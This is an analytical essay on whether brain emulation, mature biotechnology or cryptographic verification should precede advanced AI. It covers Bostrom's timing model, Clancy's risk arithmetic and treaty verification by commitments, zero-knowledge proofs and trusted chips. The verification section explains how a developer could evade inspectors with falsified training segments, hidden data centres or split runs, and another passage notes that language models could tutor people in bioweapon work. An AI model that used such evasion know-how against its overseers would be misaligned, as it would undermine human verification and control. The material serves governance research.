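Whole brain emulation would go further than a brain-computer interface by turning the brain into software. If this worked before anyone built advanced AI from scratch, the first machines as intelligent as people would have human minds. Some writers think such machines would be easier to trust and could help build AI safely.

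### How emulation would work

Bostrom and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe broadly the same process:

- Scanning. A laboratory preserves a dead brain, cuts it into very thin slices and images each slice under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
- Reconstruction. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
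- Modelling. Researchers write equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how synapses change with use. They need recordings from living brains to set the numbers in these equations, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how they behave.
- Simulation. A computer runs all the equations together and connects the result to a robotic or virtual body.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only produces the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it didn't. This matters for safety because an imitation of a trustworthy person might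 stop being trustworthy in a new situation.

### Three possible benefits

*Superintelligence 27* summarises three benefits that Bostrom considered, with objections to each.

People already know a lot about how human minds perform. Eth (2017) suggests in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that psychologists and psychiatrists could check an emulation for antisocial tendencies. But people would probably start modifying emulations, and nobody knows how a modified one would behave. Bostrom also noted that engineers can design an AI to be understandable. This objection to emulating brains first is weaker now, because today's leading AI systems learn most of their behaviour from training.

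An emulation would also inherit human motives, so nobody would have to define fairness or happiness for a machine. However, a copy may need to be more accurate to preserve someone's motives than to do useful work. Bostrom expected a cruder technology to come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Even an accurate copy might not be safe, since humans are often unkind.

The rules by which synapses change are a particular concern. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, points out that antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect mood or memory through small chemical changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then become less like the original person. According to the memo, uploading someone could easily produce a mind that is "effectively drunk or insane".

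The third possible benefit is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. Emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Eth adds that billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. But a slow takeoff gives rival groups time to catch up, and Bostrom thought a world with several competing powers would be worse. The takeoff also might not be slow, because an emulation could be useless until researchers supply the last missing piece, and then suddenly work.

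### Two transitions instead of one

Emulations wouldn't remove the need to align AI. The structure of the brain limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so Eth expects AI designed from scratch to eventually overtake emulations. Humanity would then face the risks of two transitions, one to emulations and one to AI. If aligned AI came first, it could manage the arrival of emulations.

If emulating brains has a probability *a* of causing catastrophe and building advanced AI afterward has a probability *b*, the total risk is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk. If emulation carries a 10 percent risk, emulating brains first reduces the total risk only if it brings the later AI risk below about 22 percent. If emulation carries a 20 percent risk, the later AI risk has to fall below 12.5 percent.

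Emulating brains first might reduce the risk from advanced AI for several reasons. Fast, numerous emulations would narrow the gap between a new AI and the minds trying to control it. Emulations smarter than today's researchers would bring some of the benefits of cognitive enhancement. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. Eth proposes uploading especially intelligent and ethical people, and argues that if a team of such emulations couldn't build AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed.

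But developers might not keep choosing ethical people to emulate. Eth discusses *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world where emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects them to be more careful and better coordinated than people are now. But employers would copy the most profitable workers, and fierce competition could lead companies to neglect safety. Emulations could also speed up capability work as much as safety work, in which case, in the simple race model, whichever would have finished first still would.

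Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear. Eth thinks Bostrom leaned towards building AI first, and disagrees with him.

### The coupling to neuromorphic AI

Because of technology coupling, a project that sets out to emulate a brain may produce neuromorphic AI first. Bostrom expected this to happen before even a crude emulation existed. He considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three kinds. In Eth's account of the argument, it would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it wouldn't inherit human compassion as an emulation would.

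Suppose the total risk is 20 percent if emulation comes first, counting both transitions, 30 percent if designed AI comes first, and 50 percent if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that designed AI comes first without an emulation project, but that with one, emulation has a 20 percent chance of coming first, neuromorphic AI 10 percent, and designed AI 70 percent. The total risk with the project is then 4 + 5 + 21, or 30 percent, the same as without it. Given these risks, the project helps only if emulation is more than twice as likely as neuromorphic AI to come first.

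The 50 percent figure may be too high now. In 2014, Bostrom contrasted neuromorphic AI with a mathematical approach that would force programmers to understand what they were building. The AI systems that companies have built since then are large neural networks that nobody fully understands. If neuromorphic AI were only slightly more dangerous than these systems, at 35 percent, the project would help as long as neuromorphic AI was less than twice as likely as emulation.

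Funders might also be able to improve the odds by supporting work on nanoscale probes that could take detailed measurements inside living synapses. Eth favours this work because he thinks emulation needs those measurements, while neuromorphic AI mainly needs general principles. His argument depends on emulation being impossible without such probes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a possible alternative, inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry in dead tissue, but he calls it speculative.

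According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who:

- are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem themselves;
- worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world with several competing powers;
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

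The timing condition makes sense because extra effort on one technology can change which comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. As for the last condition, someone who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible could work on AI directly, and someone who wanted it as late as possible wouldn't want to speed up either technology.

### What researchers have mapped

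In September 2026, Google and its partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The map covers 166,691 neurons (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025) and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million.

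Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping how they connect. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Schons reports that the best recordings still capture only about half of those neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. For larger brains, he expects recording every neuron to remain infeasible even after software has largely solved tracing the wiring.

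### How well the simulations work

A wiring diagram can predict some behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley built a simple model of about 140,000 fly neurons and used it to predict which ones drive feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model of 172,433 neurons, based on a map of a female fly. The researchers reused all the earlier model's settings and didn't train the new one. They traced its failures to an electrical synapse and the brain's ongoing activity, both of which a wiring diagram leaves out.

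A more famous fly simulation is less informative. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program sends taste and touch signals from the virtual body to the Berkeley brain model every 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body and passes the result to separate movement software, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The model does not include learning or hunger, and what the fly sees barely affects what it does.

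About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a preprint about a project begun in December. The team had connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who think even a randomly wired network might learn to walk this way. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly. *FlyHack* (2026) reports a related problem in a model of fly vision, where the researcher's tests of behaviour did not isolate an effect of the wiring.

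So natural behaviour would be poor evidence that a human emulation was a faithful copy. Someone who wanted to trust an emulation with dangerous work would need to know whether it still had the original person's motives, and a friendly conversation couldn't show that.

Simulations at human scale are much cruder. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses. Stanford plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such imaging can't distinguish individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues'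 terms.

### Cost and timing

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 per neuron for small animals today. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require bringing that down to about one cent per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human brain map at $86 billion.

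Progress can be quick, though. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a map of a mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole mapping project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is a technique that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Another is Google software that reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

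| Project | Estimated cost | Estimated date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human wiring map, at current equipment prices | about $100 billion | – | Schons |
| Human scan with electron microscopes | about $100 billion | – | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
| Human scan with swollen tissue and faster light microscopes | about $4 billion | – | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
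| First convincing mouse emulation | about $1 billion | 2030s | Schons |
| First human emulation | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | Schons |

Schons says the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. His date assumes that researchers first succeed with a small animal. If everything goes well, emulation would arrive at about the same time as AI that outperforms professionals, for which the Forecasting Research Institute gives median dates of 2047 and 2050. But AI may arrive sooner than that, and Schons's date for emulation is more likely to be too early than too late. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be a copy of a carefully chosen, trustworthy person.

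Advanced AI could speed up the remaining work, but preparing and scanning tissue would still take time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, emulation would probably take at least another year. One emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 of today's AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of human thought would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. These estimates are rough, but they are far from Hanson's guess that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people. Hiring more human safety researchers would probably be cheaper for the first few years.

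### Does brain mapping speed up AI?

There is some evidence that brain maps are less useful to AI engineers than Bostrom feared. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a fly's real wiring with randomised versions on simple visual tasks. The real wiring beat random networks with the same total wiring length and mix of short and long connections, but networks without those limits did better than the real wiring. The fly's layout seems to be a good way to see with limited wiring, but saving wiring matters less in software. The brain's learning rules might be more useful to AI companies, but a wiring map doesn't contain them.

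The 2026 memo also estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. The author attributes about 3 percent of AI progress to neuroscience and treats $100 million as about 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience funding. Multiplying these gives 0.2 percent of a year, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day.

A serious emulation project would cost far more. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $20 billion would bring AI forward by about five months. The author also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience research produces an idea AI researchers are missing and saves them five years. That would raise neuroscience's share of progress to 10 percent, and the same $20 billion would then bring AI forward by about 17 months. Bostrom's worry is therefore reasonable for a large project, even if a small one does little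 harm.

Supporters of brain mapping have also become less confident that it will help with AI safety. Zanichelli and colleagues mention easier alignment as one motive for emulation, because an AI built like a human brain might share human values. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but says he is now less certain that it would reduce them, because AI is developing so fast. He now puts more emphasis on medicine and basic science.

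According to the memo, emulation could help with AI safety only if governments halted AI development before it went much further. Even then, by its estimate, spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about nine days and raise the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed by less than one percentage point. Money spent on making the halt last longer would probably do more good, because it would also help people working on other approaches to alignment.

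## Should mature biotechnology come before or after advanced AI?

Mature biotechnology would let people reliably design organisms, medical treatments and defences against disease. Leaving aside genetic enhancement, having it before advanced AI could help in two ways. Better defences could limit the harm from an AI system that goes wrong or that someone misuses, and better medicine could remove one of the main reasons to build advanced AI quickly. But the same knowledge would help people make dangerous pathogens, perhaps years before advanced AI could help defend against them.

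### Defences against one kind of attack

In the 2002 passage that Nielsen reprints, Bostrom also lists protective gear and diagnostics among the biological defences to speed up. Cleaning the air in buildings and testing wastewater for pathogens would serve the same purpose.

These defences work at different stages of an outbreak. Protective equipment and clean air can work against an unidentified pathogen, so people can prepare them in advance. Detection gives early warning. Vaccines usually have to match the pathogen, so they arrive later.

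Suppose advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of being unaligned, and every unaligned AI causes a catastrophe, a third of them by using a pathogen. If defences stop half of the biological attacks, the chance of catastrophe falls from 20 percent to 16.7 percent. But the chance that the AI is unaligned is still 20 percent, and alignment researchers have as much work to do as before. At best, people who survive a failed attack get another chance to align AI.

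A very capable AI that couldn't use a pathogen would probably find another method, so biological defences are likely to help more against weaker AI systems and against people who misuse AI.

Countries also have to use the defences they have. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a study of a 2019 index in which experts rated countries' readiness for a pandemic. The ratings had almost no relationship to how well countries coped with Covid-19. Countries with more capable governments vaccinated people sooner, though Clancy warns that none of the study's positive findings are very robust.

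### Would better medicine make people less impatient?

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that people mostly justify building advanced AI by the benefits it would bring, such as cures, longer lives and cheap energy. If human scientists provided these benefits, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI. People who wanted to build it for other reasons would also lose their best public argument. He is thinking of abundance created by more intelligent humans, but the argument applies equally to cures from biotechnology.

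He adds that a society with resources to spare can do more to monitor AI developers and negotiate treaties. He cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war as evidence.

Economic theory offers some support. Clancy discusses a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while staying alive remains just as valuable. A rich society therefore gives up some growth for safety. Health's share of research spending has risen, as the model predicts.

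However, the long trend towards abundance has also produced the companies that are now racing to build advanced AI. Curing cancer wouldn't remove the profits or military advantages that these companies and their governments hope to gain. And if AI tools help find the cures, people may conclude that more powerful AI would find more. Better medicine would probably do more to weaken the public case for hurrying than to slow the race itself.

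### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait for safer AI if they care only about the length and quality of the lives of people alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that an aligned superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

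Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety work reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate with it. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. In the simplest version of the model, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

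If the result is negative, people should launch immediately. Better medicine lowers *m*₀, which lengthens the optimal wait. The table applies the formula to a case in which safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year.

| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | Best wait if AI risk starts at 20% | Best wait if AI risk starts at 50% | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
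| 40 years | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 80 years | 6.6 years | 15.3 years | 10.0% |
| 400 years | 23.7 years | 32.3 years | 1.7% |
| 1,400 years | no limit | no limit | – |

In the last row, medicine has already provided everything that superintelligence offers in this model, so there is never a reason to take the risk.

Better medicine makes less difference in a more detailed model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which assumes that superintelligence also improves life, that people value the near future more than the distant future, and that safety research goes fastest just after the AI becomes available. In one scenario, the AI is five years away and has a starting risk of 50 percent. If the death rate falls enough to give people a life expectancy of 1,400 years once the AI is available, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 80 percent,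 the best pause lengthens from 2.2 years to 7.4.

The prospect of anti-aging treatments could justify delaying superintelligence even before the treatments exist. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them would expect to still be alive.

### Objections to the timing model

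DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely it is that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Its main results therefore treat that chance as close to zero. In a reply in the comments on the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom agrees that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but adds that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments would be hard to spread around the world. These are reasons for a low estimate, but the model still doesn't include one. The omission matters because, in the simplest version of the model, even doubling people's remaining life expectancy changes the best wait from months to years.

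Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects Bostrom's approach, arguing that it ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a small risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and that he has left the interests of future generations for later work.

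Another commenter tested how much the interests of future generations might matter. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up 10 percent of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years, which is longer than doubling their life expectancy would justify. The substitution argument therefore matters most for people who care mainly about those alive today, because anyone who gives much weight to future generations already has a strong reason to wait.

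### The cost of speeding up biology

Clancy asks whether faster science is still worth having if it also helps small groups create new pandemics. He calls the period after they gain this ability the "time of perils". A philanthropist who sped up biology but not the AI that could help with defence might make this period start sooner.

In the simplest version of Clancy's model, a parent can delay the time of perils, and a year's worth of scientific progress, by one year. The extra chance of dying in each year of the perils is *d*, and the value of a lifetime is *U*. If the parent cares about one child and one grandchild, the expected loss from an extra year of danger is 2*dU*. A year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. The loss equals the gain when 2*d* is 0.386 percent, so the break-even value of *d*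 is about 0.19 percent. In Clancy's fuller models, it is about 0.12 to 0.15 percent.

Clancy estimates *d* from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks. The superforecasters' answers imply that *d* is about 0.002 percent, and the experts' imply about 0.04 percent. Both are far below the threshold, so the benefits of faster science outweigh the deaths.

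The result is less clear when Clancy includes human extinction. The experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 percent during the time of perils, which is 140 times the superforecasters' figure. Under the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-term future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's current wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

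Faster science could also reduce extinction risk if it made the rest of the time of perils safe enough to offset that period's earlier start. To do that in Clancy's model, an extra year's worth of science would have to lower the yearly risk by about 2 percent, but a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

The 2 percent threshold comes from an assumption about how long the danger lasts. In the model, the world has about a 2 percent chance each year of changing beyond recognition, for example because of advanced AI. The danger therefore lasts about 50 years on average, and reducing it by a fiftieth makes up for one extra year of it. If an aligned AI were going to end the danger in ten years, the extra science would have to reduce it by a tenth. The case for speeding up biology as a whole is therefore weaker if advanced AI is close.

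Purely defensive projects can avoid this problem because they needn't speed up dangerous capabilities. Cleaning the air, for example, doesn't require the ability to design organisms. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies. Governments could therefore put defences in place before advanced AI without trying to speed up the rest of biotechnology. But even a defence can have offensive uses. Nielsen notes that an attacker could vaccinate its own side before attacking.

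### Is the danger a reason to hurry AI?

People who expect an aligned AI to defend against engineered pathogens might want it sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for weighing this kind of ongoing danger (state risk) against the one-time danger of launching AI (step risk). Under this rule, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of survival than a year of background danger would take away.

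Suppose again that AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If the only background danger were the experts' 0.023 percent yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, waiting about 43 years to build advanced AI would minimize the total risk, and AI risk would by then be about 0.2 percent. With a background risk of 0.4 percent a year, the best wait would be about 16 years, and AI risk would then be 3.7 percent. Engineered pathogens are therefore a strong reason to hurry only if they are much more dangerous than the experts forecast, or if progress on AI safety soon stops.

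The forecasts also suggest that humanity might get through the worst of the danger without advanced AI. Clancy adjusted them to leave out futures in which AI transforms the world. The experts still expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people to rise from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13 percent by 2100. One reason for the fall may be that scientists respond quickly to a visible threat. In 2020, about one in 20 to 25 scientific papers was related to Covid-19. But the tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and that progress could make the peak higher or earlier.

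### When faster science favours defence

Faster science can favour defence even if it speeds up dangerous and protective discoveries equally. Clancy argues that large organisations usually get new capabilities first, and that people who want to cause mass harm usually work in small groups because most people wouldn't join them. For example, no group outside a government has built a nuclear weapon, while the companies behind the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 employ thousands of people.

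Suppose the stock of capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year, and small groups get each capability *T* years after large organisations. A share *s* of capabilities is protective and a share *o* is offensive. The ratio of the defences available to large organisations to the weapons available to small groups is then:

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

Faster growth raises this ratio because more new defences appear during the *T* years before small groups catch up. A brief burst of progress would raise it only temporarily, so growth has to stay faster for the effect to last.

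AI could help small groups catch up. If it gives them a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise still be waiting for, the ratio becomes:

(*s*/*o*) / [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*]

This version follows from the step before Clancy's final formula, which has a 1 in place of the first *x*. Faster science still raises the ratio as long as *x* is less than 1. The table shows the ratio for a lag of 20 years, with equal numbers of protective and offensive capabilities.

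| Share of the gap that AI closes | Ratio with 2% growth | Ratio with 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If AI raised growth from 2 to 3 percent, the ratio would improve only if AI closed less than about 27 percent of the gap. Closing half the gap would lower the ratio from 1.49 to 1.29, even with the faster growth.

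The ratio is only a rough guide to safety, because a single weapon with no effective defence could matter more than many successful vaccines. The argument also doesn't cover attacks by governments or by an unaligned advanced AI, which wouldn't have to wait for new capabilities to become cheap.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Clancy doesn't estimate *x*. He cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the skills needed for the research rather than access to materials. AI could lower that barrier by teaching people those skills. In 2023, Soice and colleagues showed that language models could act as tutors for this kind of work, but critics objected that the researchers hadn't compared the models with ordinary search engines. It was also unclear how far a model could replace practical laboratory skills that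 nobody has written down.

Bostrom argued in 2026 that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. New treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people worldwide, while specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, among other dangers. His argument is based on how quickly treatments and threats could develop, not on measurements of AI's effects. Measuring the balance would require comparing people with and without AI to see how much further it gets unskilled people towards making a biological weapon and how much sooner it gets defences to the public.

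Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to drugs and vaccines. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation without waiting for clinical trials, so these defences are the most likely to be ready before advanced AI.

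## Can cryptographic verification arrive before it is needed?

Two countries may both prefer to develop advanced AI slowly and still race, because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. If each could check the other's work, they could agree on limits and detect violations. Safety researchers would then have more time, although alignment would be no easier.

The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 depends on checks like these. Gan (2026) summarises the plan in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computers, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

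Inspectors could do much of this without cryptography, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also learn how to copy its models. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. Cryptographic verification would let a developer prove the one claim inspectors care about while revealing little else.

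### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow down would probably require checks on three things:

- Total computing power. A limit on training means little if a country has chips that nobody has counted.
- How a developer trained a model, including the data, the code and the amount of computing.
- Which model is running. A developer could show inspectors one model and use another.

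These checks depend on one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer might split a training run across several cloud providers, much as people split bank transfers to stay under a reporting threshold. Even if each provider's records were accurate, inspectors would miss the run unless they combined them.

### Commitments and sampling

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer adds random data to the file and puts it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash and can reveal the file later, so that inspectors can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into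 one, lets the developer reveal a single piece of a large record and prove that it was there from the start.

Inspectors can use commitments to check a training run:

1. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also keeps the data and settings used between each save and the next, and publishes a commitment to the whole record.
2. Inspectors choose segments of the record at random. They must do this after the commitment, or the developer could falsify only the segments they won't check.
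3. The developer reveals those segments, and inspectors repeat the training in each one.
4. If the weights they get don't match the next save, the record is false.

If a share *f* of the segments is false, *n* random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 percent false and 300 checks, that is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so inspectors find at least one false segment with about 95 percent probability. This probability hardly depends on the length of the training run, so in a run of 100,000 segments, inspectors repeat only 0.3 percent of the work.

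Small lies are much harder to catch. If only 0.1 percent of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent. A developer might need only one false segment, for instance to swap in weights from a secret training run. If there are 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. So inspectors would also need to look for suspicious segments, such as one in which the model suddenly improves.

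Repeating a training run also doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer could exploit. They also see the developer's weights and data for every segment they repeat. Rivals might accept a sealed facility that both of them guard and that releases only the result of each check.

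Sampling can also help show which model is running. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to everything the model computes while producing an answer, then reveals a few paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. But the proof includes some of the model's weights, so frequent checks would gradually reveal more of them.

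### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a particular model produced an answer, the developer commits to the model's weights and translates the computation into equations between polynomials. The checker then tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million points, so if the checker chooses from 2^128 points, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. The test will therefore almost certainly catch a single wrong step in the computation, whereas checking a random sample of steps would probably miss it.

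The disadvantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that they take a lot of computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system that takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests smaller models on ordinary processors. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can share the work. In this system, the checker compares the commitment with the model that the developer announced.

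*zkLLMPoT* (2026) used the largest model in these recent tests, with 13 billion parameters. The time below for its system covers 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

| System | Largest model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | one run | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

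The systems ran on different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long. If that trend continued, a trillion-parameter model would need about 16 minutes for 512 tokens. If the time instead grew in proportion to size beyond 13 billion parameters, the same model would need 2.8 hours.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving what the model computed. In each training step, the model processes some data, an algorithm works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* covers only the first of these stages, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes systems that go further, including Kaizen, which is designed to make combining proofs of many training steps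 practical. With ZkAudit, a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights, and auditors can ask further questions later.

Proving only a random sample of training steps could lower the cost of such proofs. If a training step processes 4 million tokens, proving the forward part of one step for the 13-billion-parameter model would take one machine 11.8 days at *zkLLMPoT*'s speed. Proving the forward part of 300 randomly chosen steps would take 1,000 machines about three and a half days. For a trillion-parameter model, the two trends above give between 26 and 272 days for the same number of steps and machines. Proving the backward part would take additional time. This is expensive, but a large developer under a treaty might be able to afford it.

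### Trusted hardware

A chip can also provide evidence of what software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with the key, and inspectors check the signature. This adds little computation however large the model is, because the chip signs a short hash instead of proving every calculation.

Cryptographic verification is difficult because rivals have to trust the hardware. If American companies design the chips, China has to believe that they didn't keep copies of the keys or build in a back door. The United States has to believe that Chinese engineers with physical access to the chips can't extract the keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster to avoid this problem. Inspectors could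 check the developer's account of what happened inside against this record.

Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

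*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this method for enforcing export controls, along with audits of the computing power that cloud providers sell. It argues that export controls give governments a chance to test methods they might later need for an international agreement. Once manufacturers add new features to their chips, it may not take long for chips with those features to provide most of the world's computing power. If total computing power doubles every six months, chips installed in the past two years provide 94 percent of it.

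### Undeclared computers

None of these methods can reveal a computer that its owner has kept secret. A developer can give inspectors an accurate record of one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly excludes this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that financial regulators can work through banks, whereas a company that owns its computers needs no intermediary.

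To find hidden computers, governments would have to trace chips from the factory, inspect sites and look for unexplained heat or power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the policies found in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and one source alone lists up to a hundred policies. The policies include satellite surveillance with visible and infrared cameras.

Verification can establish that a developer followed the agreed training procedure, but not that the model is aligned, because the procedure may still produce a model with the wrong goals.

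### How long could an agreement last?

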